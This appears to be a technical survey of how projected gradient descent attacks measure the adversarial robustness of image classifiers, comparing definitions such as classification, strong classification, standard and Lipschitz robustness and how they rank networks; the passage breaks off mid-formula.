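# Measuring Adversarial Robustness with Projected Gradient Descent under Different Definitions of Robustness

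## What an attack can and cannot measure

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to have very little of it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network to sort Fashion-MNIST images, which are 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, into ten classes. The network classified 91.61% of the 10,000 test images correctly, but it classified none correctly when an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

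Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves an input in a direction that raises the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it moves too far from the original. It is the usual tool for measuring robustness. The tester attacks every test image and counts those on which the attack fails. The count depends on what the tester treats as a failure by the network, how far the attack may move the image and how long it searches. Changing any of these may change which network ranks as the most robust.

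### Networks, gradients and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns m numbers, one score per class. For a Fashion-MNIST image n is 784, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and m is 10. The raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Many networks finish with a softmax, which turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

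$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and therefore the prediction, but changes the distances between outputs. Some definitions of robustness depend on those distances.

A loss function measures how bad an output is. The most common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is near zero when p is close to one. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each entry of this gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter, and together the entries give the direction of steepest increase. The gradient describes the slope only at the input where it was computed, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away.

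"Small" needs a way of measuring size. Two norms are common. For a change δ to the input,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A perturbation radius can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change with an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore five times as large as the uniform one under L∞, but less than a fifth as large under L2.

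The ε-ball around a clean input x̂ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under L∞ the ball is a cube, and for a 784-pixel image it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check one at a time. An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the network misclassifies. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the network classify the clean image correctly.

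The usual definitions of robustness all ask the same kind of question about a clean input:

$$\forall x:\ \|x-\hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ P(x)$$

Robustness at x̂ means that a property P holds for every x within ε of x̂, and the definitions differ in P. The property can be that the true class keeps the highest score, that its score stays above a threshold, that the output moves at most a fixed distance, or that the output moves at most a fixed multiple of the distance from x̂ to x.

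An attacker looks for a counterexample to robustness. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions on the altered input: it must be admissible, lie within the distance limit, and produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Admissibility matters in practice because a point within the distance limit may have a pixel darker than black, in which case it is not an image. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) allows the region to be any box of inputs, rather than only a ball around a test example. One such box contains all the sensor readings for which an approaching aircraft is distant and slow.

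### Three ways to score a network

At a single input, a definition of robustness either holds or fails. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defines three measures of a whole network's robustness over a set X of inputs. In the formulas, B(x̂, ε) is the ε-ball around x̂, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

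Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs for which the property holds everywhere in the ball:

$$\mathrm{CSat}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in X} \mathbb{I}\big[\forall x\in B(\hat{x},\varepsilon): P(x)\big]$$

Constraint security checks only one point in each ball, the point A(x̂) that an attack A comes up with:

$$\mathrm{CSec}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in X} \mathbb{I}\big[P(A(\hat{x}))\big]$$

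Constraint accuracy checks a set S(x̂, n) of n points drawn uniformly at random from each ball:

$$\mathrm{CAcc}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in X} \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S(\hat{x},n)} \mathbb{I}[P(x)]\Big)$$

Casadio and colleagues wrote these formulas for the training set but calculated satisfaction figures on 200 test images. Flinkow and colleagues restate constraint security and constraint accuracy for the test set, which is better because a network may behave unusually well around its training examples.

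Ideally, one would measure constraint satisfaction, but it covers infinitely many points per input and so takes a lot of computation. Constraint security takes one run of the attack per input, and constraint accuracy takes almost no computation. Casadio and colleagues describe constraint accuracy as an estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation. That description is generous, because it assumes that users' images differ from the test images by uniform random noise.

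Testing a network at random points can give very different results from testing it with an attack. Flinkow and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tested whether any output could move by more than 0.05 within an L∞ radius of 0.3. The network classified 99.30% of clean test images correctly. Its constraint accuracy, measured at random points, was 85.64%, while its constraint security, measured under PGD, was 0.49%. A random draw can also land on a violation that an attack has missed, so neither figure bounds the other.

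Most papers report "robust accuracy" instead, but they define it in two ways. Durgule defines it as the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under a fixed attack, which is constraint security for the property that the true class has the highest score. Doldo and colleagues define it as the share that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation, which is constraint satisfaction for the same property, and use the attack's result as an estimate of it. For other properties, constraint security can be very different from any kind of accuracy. For example, a network that returns the same ten scores for every image would have 100% constraint security for a property that limits how much the output changes, but only 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

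### Why an attack errs in one direction

A single counterexample disproves a claim about every point in a ball. If an attack finds one, anyone can check it by measuring its distance from the clean input and running the network on it once. An attack that finds no counterexample establishes only that the property held at the points it tried.

The formulas give the same result. If P holds everywhere in the ball, it holds at A(x̂), as long as the attack really did stay inside the ball. Every input that counts towards constraint satisfaction therefore counts towards constraint security as well, and

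$$\mathrm{CSat}(X) \le \mathrm{CSec}(X)$$

Suppose an attack breaks six of ten test inputs. It misses a seventh that is breakable, and the other three are safe. The attack gives a constraint security of 40%, while the true constraint satisfaction is 30%. A better attack could lower the 40% to 30%, but no attack that stays within the rules could lower it further.

The inequality holds only when both figures are for the same network, inputs, property and radius (in the same norm). Casadio and colleagues measured constraint security on networks with 100 neurons in the first layer, but cut that layer to 30 neurons to measure constraint satisfaction, so that their verification software could handle the networks. Subtracting one of their figures from the other would therefore not give the number of violations that PGD missed.

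PGD sometimes misses adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation ball. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten "eight" that a network still classified correctly after the worst change PGD could find. An exact solver then searched the same ball and found an image that the network classified as a "two". That image was in a corner of the ball, and following the gradients did not lead PGD there.

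In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such cases on purpose. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the ball and to resist attack everywhere else. They discarded every input on which an attack succeeded, using PGD with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps, and also AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. This left 206 inputs with planted violations, on which constraint security is 100% and constraint satisfaction is 0%. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5, so the attack had a very small target. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, and these inputs had at most 75 numbers each. Still, the results show that even a long list of failed attacks does not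 prove robustness.

True robust accuracy can sometimes be computed exactly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), an exact solver found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every test image on two networks, taking about ten hours per network on eight processors. More often, a verifier can prove only some of the inputs safe, and its count is then a lower bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses both counts to place the true figure between the share of inputs proved safe and the share that survived the attack.

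### How the error can reverse a ranking

An overestimate would do little harm to a comparison if it were the same for every network. Write m for the share of inputs that are breakable but that the attack misses. Constraint security is then constraint satisfaction plus m, and for two networks A and B

$$\mathrm{CSec}_A - \mathrm{CSec}_B = (\mathrm{CSat}_A - \mathrm{CSat}_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

Let A be the network from the ten-input example, with 30% satisfaction and 10% missed, so its measured satisfaction is 40%. Suppose that on ten inputs to network B, the same attack breaks five and misses three, leaving two that are safe. B's measured satisfaction is 50%, but its true satisfaction is only 20%. The attack ranks B above A, even though B is less robust, because B is harder to attack with this method.

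Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this gap obscurity. They define it as the true adversarial risk, meaning the average worst loss within the radius, minus the risk measured with a given attack. Obscurity can therefore vary between attacks on the same network. They also found that stronger attacks reversed a published comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. In the original evaluation, PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, had scored 75%, and a network trained on adversarial examples had scored 47%. Under the stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10%, while the adversarially trained network's score barely dropped.

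Unequal tests have the same effect as unequal misses. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small MNIST networks against different one-step attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Their "L∞-bounded" attack scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the largest entry moves by ε and the rest move less. Both stay inside the same L∞ ball. At their largest radius, 32/255, the comparison went like this:

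| Network trained against | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the scaled-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Scaled-gradient attack | 19.2% | 74.1% |

When each network faces only the attack it trained on, scaled-gradient training scores 74.1% and FGSM training scores 53.3%. But when both networks face FGSM, the one trained on scaled gradients is 34 points behind, and when both face the scaled-gradient attack, they are about level. The 74.1% therefore mostly reflects a weak attack. Even the 53.3% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one, since a single step is a very short search.

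Attacking two networks with the same settings removes the unfairness of using different settings, but the attack may still miss more adversarial examples on one network than on the other. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended image classifier, but thousands for some images. The same number of steps can therefore be enough for one network and too few for another.

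### Two meanings of "attack strength"

Papers often report that robustness falls under "stronger" attacks, but the word has several meanings. Casadio and colleagues use it for the perturbation radius, and their graph captions give ε as the measure of attack strength. Doldo and colleagues use it for how well the search succeeds within a fixed radius, so a stronger attack is one that causes more misclassifications. Strength in this sense usually takes more search effort, the computation spent looking for a violation, but search effort can sometimes be reduced without weakening the attack. Doldo and colleagues do this by stopping PGD as soon as it returns to a point it has already visited, since from there it can only repeat itself. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses strength to mean the search effort itself, and reports "attack-strength sweeps" from 10 to 100 PGD steps.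 It calls the number of steps the "attack budget", which is easily confused with "perturbation budget", the term Ismalej and colleagues use for ε. Dreossi and colleagues tie strength to how much the attacker knows about the network.

More search effort leaves true constraint satisfaction unchanged and can only improve the estimate, provided the tester keeps every violation found. If the estimate drops, the earlier one was too high. A larger radius changes what is being measured. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so true satisfaction can only fall or stay level, and a drop does not suggest that the figure for the smaller radius was wrong. One of Durgule's networks, trained on adversarial examples at a radius of 0.1, kept 72.98% accuracy at that radius and 8.35% at 0.2, with twenty PGD steps and three restarts both times. Both figures can be correct. Likewise, a falling line on one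 of Casadio and colleagues' graphs shows a network failing more often as perturbations grow, but does not show whether PGD searched hard enough at any point on the line.

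## Choosing the definition of robustness to test

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide what counts as a violation. Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions, which differ in the property P that must hold throughout the ε-ball. A network can satisfy one definition and violate another on the same image.

### The four definitions

In the formulas, f(x)ᵢ is the network's score for class i, and y is the label of the clean input. In the norm formulas, δ was a change to the input, but from here on it is a limit on the change in the output.

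Classification robustness (CR) requires the true class to keep the highest score:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon):\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x)_y > f(x)_i \ \text{ for every } i\neq y$$

CR requires the margin to stay positive throughout the ball. It suits a system that acts only on the predicted class. The strict inequality matters because with ≥, a network that gives all ten classes the same score would satisfy CR at every input. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) defines CR with ≥.

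Strong classification robustness (SCR) looks only at the true class's score and requires it to stay above a threshold η:

$$\mathrm{SCR}(\varepsilon,\eta):\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x)_y > \eta$$

Casadio and colleagues took SCR from DL2, a method for turning logical rules into training losses. SCR suited training because a single score provides a useful gradient, whereas picking out the highest-scoring class doesn't. That is now a much weaker reason to prefer SCR, because Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues wrote CR as a set of comparisons between pairs of scores and trained networks on it, using DL2 among other methods. SCR still makes sense for a system that acts only when the network is confident.

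Standard robustness (SR) limits how far the whole output can move from the output on the clean input:

$$\mathrm{SR}(\varepsilon,\delta):\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le\delta$$

The formula for SR contains no label, so SR also applies to networks without classes, such as one that steers a drone. Casadio and colleagues present SR as the goal of adversarial training. Adversarial training matches SR only loosely, because it usually measures loss against the label, which makes it at least as close to CR as to SR.

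Lipschitz robustness (LR) makes the limit on the output proportional to the distance the input has moved:

$$\mathrm{LR}(\varepsilon,L):\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le L\,\|x-\hat{x}\|$$

LR suits a system in which tiny input changes should have only tiny effects on the output. It is weaker than ordinary Lipschitz continuity because it compares each x only with x̂, while Lipschitz continuity limits how much the output can change between every pair of inputs.

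### Which definitions imply which

LR implies SR. Inside the ball the input moves by at most ε, so

$$\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\| \le L\,\|x-\hat{x}\| \le L\varepsilon$$

and a network that satisfies LR(ε, L) also satisfies SR(ε, εL). The reverse fails, because SR lets the output move by the full δ however little the input has moved.

SCR implies CR if the outputs are softmax probabilities and η is above 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1, so when the true class has more than half, no other class can have a higher probability. With a lower threshold, such as η = 0.4, the true class could have 42% and another class 50%, which satisfies SCR but violates CR. CR does not imply SCR either, because a true class with only 30% can still be the highest of ten.

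SR implies CR only for some inputs. Suppose the network classifies x̂ correctly with margin M, and measure the output distance in L∞. Under SR the true class's score can fall by at most δ, and any other score can rise by at most δ, so for every other class i

$$f(x)_y - f(x)_i \ \ge\ M - 2\delta$$

If M is greater than 2δ, the right-hand side is positive and CR holds. The factor of 2 can't be reduced in general, because scores of 1 and 0 can both move to 0.5 when δ is 0.5. If the output distance is L2, the factor drops to √2, because δ then limits the combined movement of the two scores.

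Replacing SR with LR changes the condition to M > 2Lε. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) uses this condition to guarantee that a prediction won't change. The prediction therefore stays the same at any radius below M/(2L), which is 0.3 when the margin M is 6 and L is 10. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the same bound and shows that it is tight.

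The assumption that the network classifies x̂ correctly is essential. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this kind of guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about the clean image, the same calculation proves that it stays wrong throughout the ball.

### Where the definitions disagree

The guarantee doesn't cover images with a small clean margin, and for these SR and CR can give opposite results. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined handwritten sevens, one clear and one that could almost be a nine. The table applies CR and SR to their numbers, assuming that the probabilities of "7" and "9" sum to 1 and that δ is 0.1.

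| Probability of "7", clean → perturbed | Prediction after the change | CR | SR with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45% | 9 | violated | violated |
| 51% → 91% | 7 | holds | violated |
| 51% → 49% | 9 | violated | holds |

The two definitions agree on the clear digit. On the uncertain one, a two-point drop in confidence to 49% changes the class and violates only CR, while a forty-point rise to 91% keeps the class and violates only SR. Casadio and colleagues conclude that CR gives the wrong answer in both cases. They are right if the scores matter, for instance when a person checks every digit the network is unsure of, because the rise to 91% would let an ambiguous digit skip the check. But if a machine uses only the top class, the rise does no harm and the drop to 49% changes the result.

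SCR with η = 0.52 fails on the uncertain digit even without an attack, because the ball includes the clean image and its 51% is below the threshold. Under LR, whether the drop from 51% to 49% is allowed depends on how far the input moved. For a perturbation of size 0.1, L must be at least 0.2 to allow the drop. For one of size 0.001, L must be at least 20.

Real images behave like this too. In *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) took a CIFAR-10 photograph that a network correctly labelled a truck with 51.04% confidence. Perturbations of up to 16/255 raised the confidence in "truck" to 96.57% or lowered it to 3.7%. Another network still labelled a picture a ship after its confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21%. This change is allowed under CR but violates SCR at any threshold above 0.5 and SR at any δ below about 0.74.

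### Neither CR nor SCR is stronger on raw logits

The proof that SCR implies CR relies on softmax outputs having a fixed sum, so one can rise only if another falls. Logits don't have this constraint. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues apply both definitions to logits and call CR the stronger of the two, because SCR bounds only one logit and doesn't prevent the predicted label from changing.

They are right that SCR doesn't imply CR on logits. With η = 0.7, the true class can have a logit of 1 while another class has a logit of 3. But CR doesn't imply SCR either, so it isn't logically stronger. If the true class has a logit of 0.2 and all the others have −1, the prediction is correct even though the true class's logit is below 0.7.

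A network can even be made to pass SCR on logits without changing any of its predictions. Adding 1,000 to the bias of every output neuron raises all ten logits by 1,000. The differences between the logits stay the same, and so do the softmax probabilities and the result under CR, but the true class's logit now exceeds any ordinary threshold.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for MNIST and 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST, which would be demanding as probabilities but can be very lenient as logits. If the true class has a logit of 0.7 and the other nine have 0, softmax gives it a probability of only 18%. This may partly explain why their networks passed SCR much more often than CR in formal verification.

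The experiments of Casadio and colleagues have a similar mismatch. Their argument that SCR implies CR relies on a softmax layer, but their networks ended in a clamp, which limits scores to between −100 and 100. They kept the threshold of 0.52, which is barely above the midpoint of that scale, so a network can satisfy this version of SCR and still misclassify the image.

A tester who wants a probability threshold but has to work with logits can convert one into the other. For m classes and a margin M, the true class's softmax probability p satisfies

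$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-M}} \ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

The lower end corresponds to all the other classes tying for second place, and the upper end to only one other class having a non-negligible probability. Afzal and colleagues use bounds of this kind to test confidence with verifiers that can't handle softmax. For ten classes and η = 0.52, a margin above 2.28 guarantees that the probability exceeds the threshold, while a margin below 0.08 guarantees that it doesn't. Between those values, whether the probability exceeds the threshold depends on the other logits.

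### Every ReLU network satisfies LR for some L

Casadio and colleagues also write that some models satisfy SR but don't satisfy LR for any L. They argue that, for any fixed L, the inequality fails once x and x̂ are close enough. But when the function is continuous, the output difference shrinks too, so whether the inequality fails depends on how fast that difference shrinks relative to the distance between x and x̂.

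The claim is true for functions in general. One example is f(x) = √|x| with a clean input of 0. Within a radius of ε, the output changes by at most √ε, so SR holds with δ = √ε. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/√|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no L can bound it.

Every ReLU network satisfies Lipschitz robustness (LR) for some finite L. The network alternates linear layers with the function max(0, z), which never increases the distance between two values. A linear layer can increase distances by only a finite factor, which under L∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives an L that holds for the whole network. For example, a network with two linear layers whose factors are 20 and 5 satisfies LR with L = 100 everywhere. The clamp that Casadio and colleagues added doesn't increase distances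 either, so their networks also satisfy LR for some L.

The same reasoning applies to most architectures. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes that any network with finite weights and Lipschitz activation functions is Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues extend this to all standard feed-forward layers except attention.

What is true of ReLU networks is that SR doesn't guarantee LR for an L chosen in advance. Consider a tiny network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

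$$f(x) = \delta\,\big[\max(0,kx) - \max(0,kx-1)\big]$$

Its output is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to δ at x = 1/k, and stays there. The output never changes by more than δ, so SR holds at x̂ = 0 for every radius. The slope of the rise is δk, which exceeds any L the tester has picked if k is large enough.

So the useful question is how small L can be, not whether a network satisfies LR for some L. Brau and colleagues explain that the product of the layer factors is usually far too large an estimate of L, and *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Casadio and colleagues report that none of their networks satisfied LR on any image, but this result is for L = 10 and doesn't rule out that the networks satisfy LR for a larger L.

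### The effect of output scale

Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 leaves their order unchanged, so every prediction and every result under CR stays the same. But the same change to an input now moves the logits only a tenth as far. If the smallest δ for which the network satisfied SR was 10, it is now 1, and the smallest L that works for LR also falls by a factor of 10. Some training methods divide the logits by a temperature τ, and *LiST* points out that this multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1/τ.

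A difference in logit scale can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose that an attack moves network A's two logits from (40, 0) to (28, 5), and network B's from (10, 0) to (3, 5). With δ = 10, A violates SR because one of its logits moved by 12, and B satisfies it because its logits moved by at most 7. However, the attack makes B misclassify the input, while A still predicts the right class.

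Even a network that gives every input the same scores satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0. It satisfies CR only for images of the class it always predicts. An SR or LR figure therefore means little without the network's accuracy.

Applying softmax before measuring puts all networks' outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, but the results still depend on the scale of the logits. If a two-class network's margin falls from 50 to 20 under attack, the true class's probability stays almost exactly 1. If the same network's logits are divided by 10, the margin falls from 5 to 2 and the probability falls from 99.3% to 88.1%. With δ = 0.05, the original network satisfies SR and the rescaled one violates it. Shrinking the logits can therefore make SR harder to pass, and a network can do well on SR by being extremely confident about everything. SCR also depends on scale. If the true class has a logit of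 5 and the other nine have 0, the true class's probability is 94%, but it drops to 15% when the logits are divided by 10.

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the radius M/(2L), because it divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same number. A small L isn't evidence of robustness by itself, since dividing any network's logits by L gives a network that makes the same predictions and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This helps to explain why *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) found that restricting networks to a constant of 1 doesn't limit what they can express. To compare networks on SR or LR, a tester could first divide each network's logits by its median clean margin, so that δ and L are roughly comparable across networks.

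### Setting δ, η and L

CR has no second parameter, so Casadio and colleagues rate it the easiest of the four to interpret. The other three require the tester to choose a second parameter for the output, which makes sense only after fixing the output's scale.

Under L∞, δ is easy to interpret on softmax probabilities, where 0.05 means that no class's probability may move by more than five percentage points. By the 2δ rule, an input that meets this limit also keeps its predicted class if its top two probabilities are more than ten points apart. On logits, the clean margins are the best guide to choosing δ. Casadio and colleagues set δ to 10 on their scale from −100 to 100, so SR guaranteed the class only for images with a clean margin above 20. If most margins are smaller than 2δ, a good SR figure is little evidence of robustness to misclassification.

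For SCR on probabilities, η should be above 0.5, and values just above it, such as DL2's 0.52, stay closest to CR. With a higher threshold, SCR requires a network to be confident on the clean image and to stay confident under attack. The share of inputs that satisfy SCR can't exceed the share whose clean confidence is above η, and reporting both shares shows how many failures the attack caused.

L is the hardest to choose because it relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for the output probabilities to move no more than twice as far as the pixels. The value of L also depends on the scale of the pixel values. An L of 10 for pixels between 0 and 1 is equivalent to an L of about 0.04 for pixels between 0 and 255.

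One practical way to set L is to take L = δ/ε, which gives LR and SR the same limit at the edge of the ball and makes LR stricter everywhere inside it. Casadio and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 and an L of 10, which allow the output to move by at most 1, while their SR setting allowed 10. Matching the two would have taken an L of 100. Any difference they found between networks trained for LR and networks trained for SR may therefore come partly from a limit ten times as tight, and only partly from the form of the definition.

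### What to compare the perturbed prediction with

CR compares the perturbed prediction with the label, while SR and LR compare the perturbed output with the clean output. Casadio and colleagues prefer the clean output, because comparing with the label mixes robustness with accuracy. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three versions of this choice. Write h(x) for the predicted class and c(x) for the true one. A perturbed input x then counts as adversarial under the following conditions:

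| Definition | Condition | The perturbed prediction differs from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x) ≠ h(x̂) | the clean prediction |
| Corrupted instance | h(x) ≠ c(x̂) | the original label |
| Error region | h(x) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the perturbed input |

The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions agree whenever the network classifies the clean input correctly. The corrupted instance and error region definitions agree whenever the perturbation doesn't change the true class. Small changes to clear photographs usually don't change the true class, so for these images the choice of definition mostly affects how the tester counts the ones the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

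The choice of definition can change the reported robustness. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack changes its prediction on 300 of those and on 80 of the 100 it misclassified. Under the prediction-change definition, 620 images count as robust, or 62%. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the misclassified images count as failures even before the attack, so only 600 are robust, or 60%. If only the correctly classified images are attacked, the reported figure is 600 out of 900, or 67%.

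CR uses the corrupted-instance condition. Brau and colleagues reach the same measure by defining robustness by prediction change and then counting only inputs that the network also classifies correctly. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, choose the corrupted-instance condition because a network that always gives the same wrong answer counts as robust under prediction change. They rule out the error region because nobody has labelled the perturbed images.

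Diochnos and colleagues nevertheless argue for the error region as the default, because it is the only one of the three definitions under which every successful attack makes the classifier wrong. A perfect classifier has no errors for an attacker to find, but it can look fragile under the other two definitions, prediction change and corrupted instance. When a real boundary between classes runs through the ball, the perfect classifier correctly changes its answer, and both definitions count that change as a failure.

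The opposite error is also possible, and Diochnos and colleagues show how large it can get. Their inputs are random strings of bits, and the true rule is that certain bits must all be 1. The learned rule has the same form but may require different bits. Robustness is the average number of bits an attacker must flip. If the learned rule requires 100 bits, an attacker needs about 50 flips to change its prediction, because half of the 100 bits are already 1 in a typical string. Suppose the true rule requires only five bits. Setting those five to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost certainly still predicts "no". An attacker can therefore always reach a mistake within six flips, but prediction change gives a robustness of about 50 because the learned rule doesn't respond to flips that change the correct answer.

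Tests on images can't easily detect a network that keeps its answer when the true class has changed, because the true class rarely changes within a small perturbation radius. It might change within a large radius, and a high stability score could then include images on which the network should have changed its answer.

### Images near a class boundary

Casadio and colleagues advise avoiding CR and SCR where possible, because some images lie close to a true boundary between classes, where a small change should change the label. If two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. CR then requires the network to assign that point to both classes, which is impossible.

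A tester can check how often this happens. Casadio and colleagues accept that CR's assumption is usually valid because most datasets give each image a single label. That is weak evidence, because people who label images often have to pick one class even when they are unsure. Measuring the distances between differently labelled images gives better evidence. Under L∞, two images are more than 2ε apart if even one pixel differs by more than 2ε. At ε = 0.1, 2ε is a fifth of the range from black to white, and a picture of a shirt and a picture of a sandal will easily differ by more than that in at least one pixel.

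If every pair of differently labelled inputs is more than 2ε apart, CR never requires two different labels for the same point. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* proves that a network function then exists that classifies every input correctly and is provably robust on all of them, though training may not find it. Even with this separation, some points in the ball around an input may not deserve that input's label, as with an ambiguous seven.

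CR still seems the best default for comparing classifiers. Output scale doesn't affect it, it needs no second parameter, and a constant network can't score well on it. SR is also worth measuring if another system or a person will use the scores.

Where particular classes overlap, a tester can relax CR for those classes alone. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues do this on Fashion-MNIST with a property that separates five kinds of clothing from three kinds of footwear. If the image shows a shirt, the shirt logit must be at least as high as every footwear logit, but the coat logit may be higher. Any network that satisfies CR also satisfies this property. A similar idea helps outside image classification, where several answers may be acceptable. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) describe a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the network may advise a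 weak or strong turn in either direction, but it must not output "clear of conflict".

### Allowing low-confidence mistakes

Afzal and colleagues propose a different relaxation, which ignores misclassifications that the network itself is unsure about. Their relaxed robustness uses the softmax probability of the predicted class as the network's confidence and adds a threshold τ:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Conf}(x)<\tau \ \text{ or } \ h(x)=h(\hat{x})$$

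In one of their examples, a network correctly classifies an image of a horse with 85.64% confidence, and a perturbation of up to 16/255 changes the classification to "deer" with 24.13% confidence. The network is therefore not robust at that image under the usual definition, but it is robust when τ is 80%, because a verifier proved that no perturbation within the radius produces a wrong classification with at least 80% confidence.

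This makes sense if the finished system rejects predictions below τ, for example by passing them to a person. If the system acts on every prediction, the deer is still a mistake. Relaxed robustness also depends heavily on output scale. Dividing the logits by a large enough number pushes every confidence below τ, so the network passes the test on every image even though its predicted classes haven't changed.

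The verifier's failures also need careful reading, because some may be mistakes that the definition was supposed to allow. Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence condition with one on logits. At τ = 80%, their check reports a failure when a wrong class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1.39, but with ten classes, that lead guarantees only 31% confidence. A tester using PGD can avoid this problem by computing each candidate's softmax confidence directly.

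Afzal and colleagues also define a stricter property that resembles SCR but avoids its problem with uncertain images. If the network's confidence on the clean image is at least τ₁, it must predict the same class with confidence above a lower threshold τ₂ throughout the ball. Images below τ₁ pass automatically. In their tests, τ₁ was 57.5% and τ₂ was between 30% and 40%. The seven at 51% would therefore be exempt, and the ship that fell from 96.17% to 22.21% would violate the property. A network can improve its score by being less confident on clean images, so a tester should report how many images were exempt.

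## Building the attack for the chosen definition

PGD can test any of the four definitions, but it needs an attack loss to maximize. This loss should rise as the network's output gets closer to violating the chosen definition. With a poor attack loss, PGD finds fewer violations and gives no error message, so the network looks more robust than it is.

### The steps of PGD

The tester chooses a clean input x̂, a radius ε, a step size α and an attack loss ℓ. PGD then works as follows:

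1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the ε-ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attack loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, according to g.
4. If the step has left the allowed region, project the point back into it.
5. Run the network at the new point and check the property P. If P fails, record the point as a counterexample and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

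Flinkow (2025), in *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch*, combines steps 3 and 4 into one formula for L∞. With α as the step size, it is

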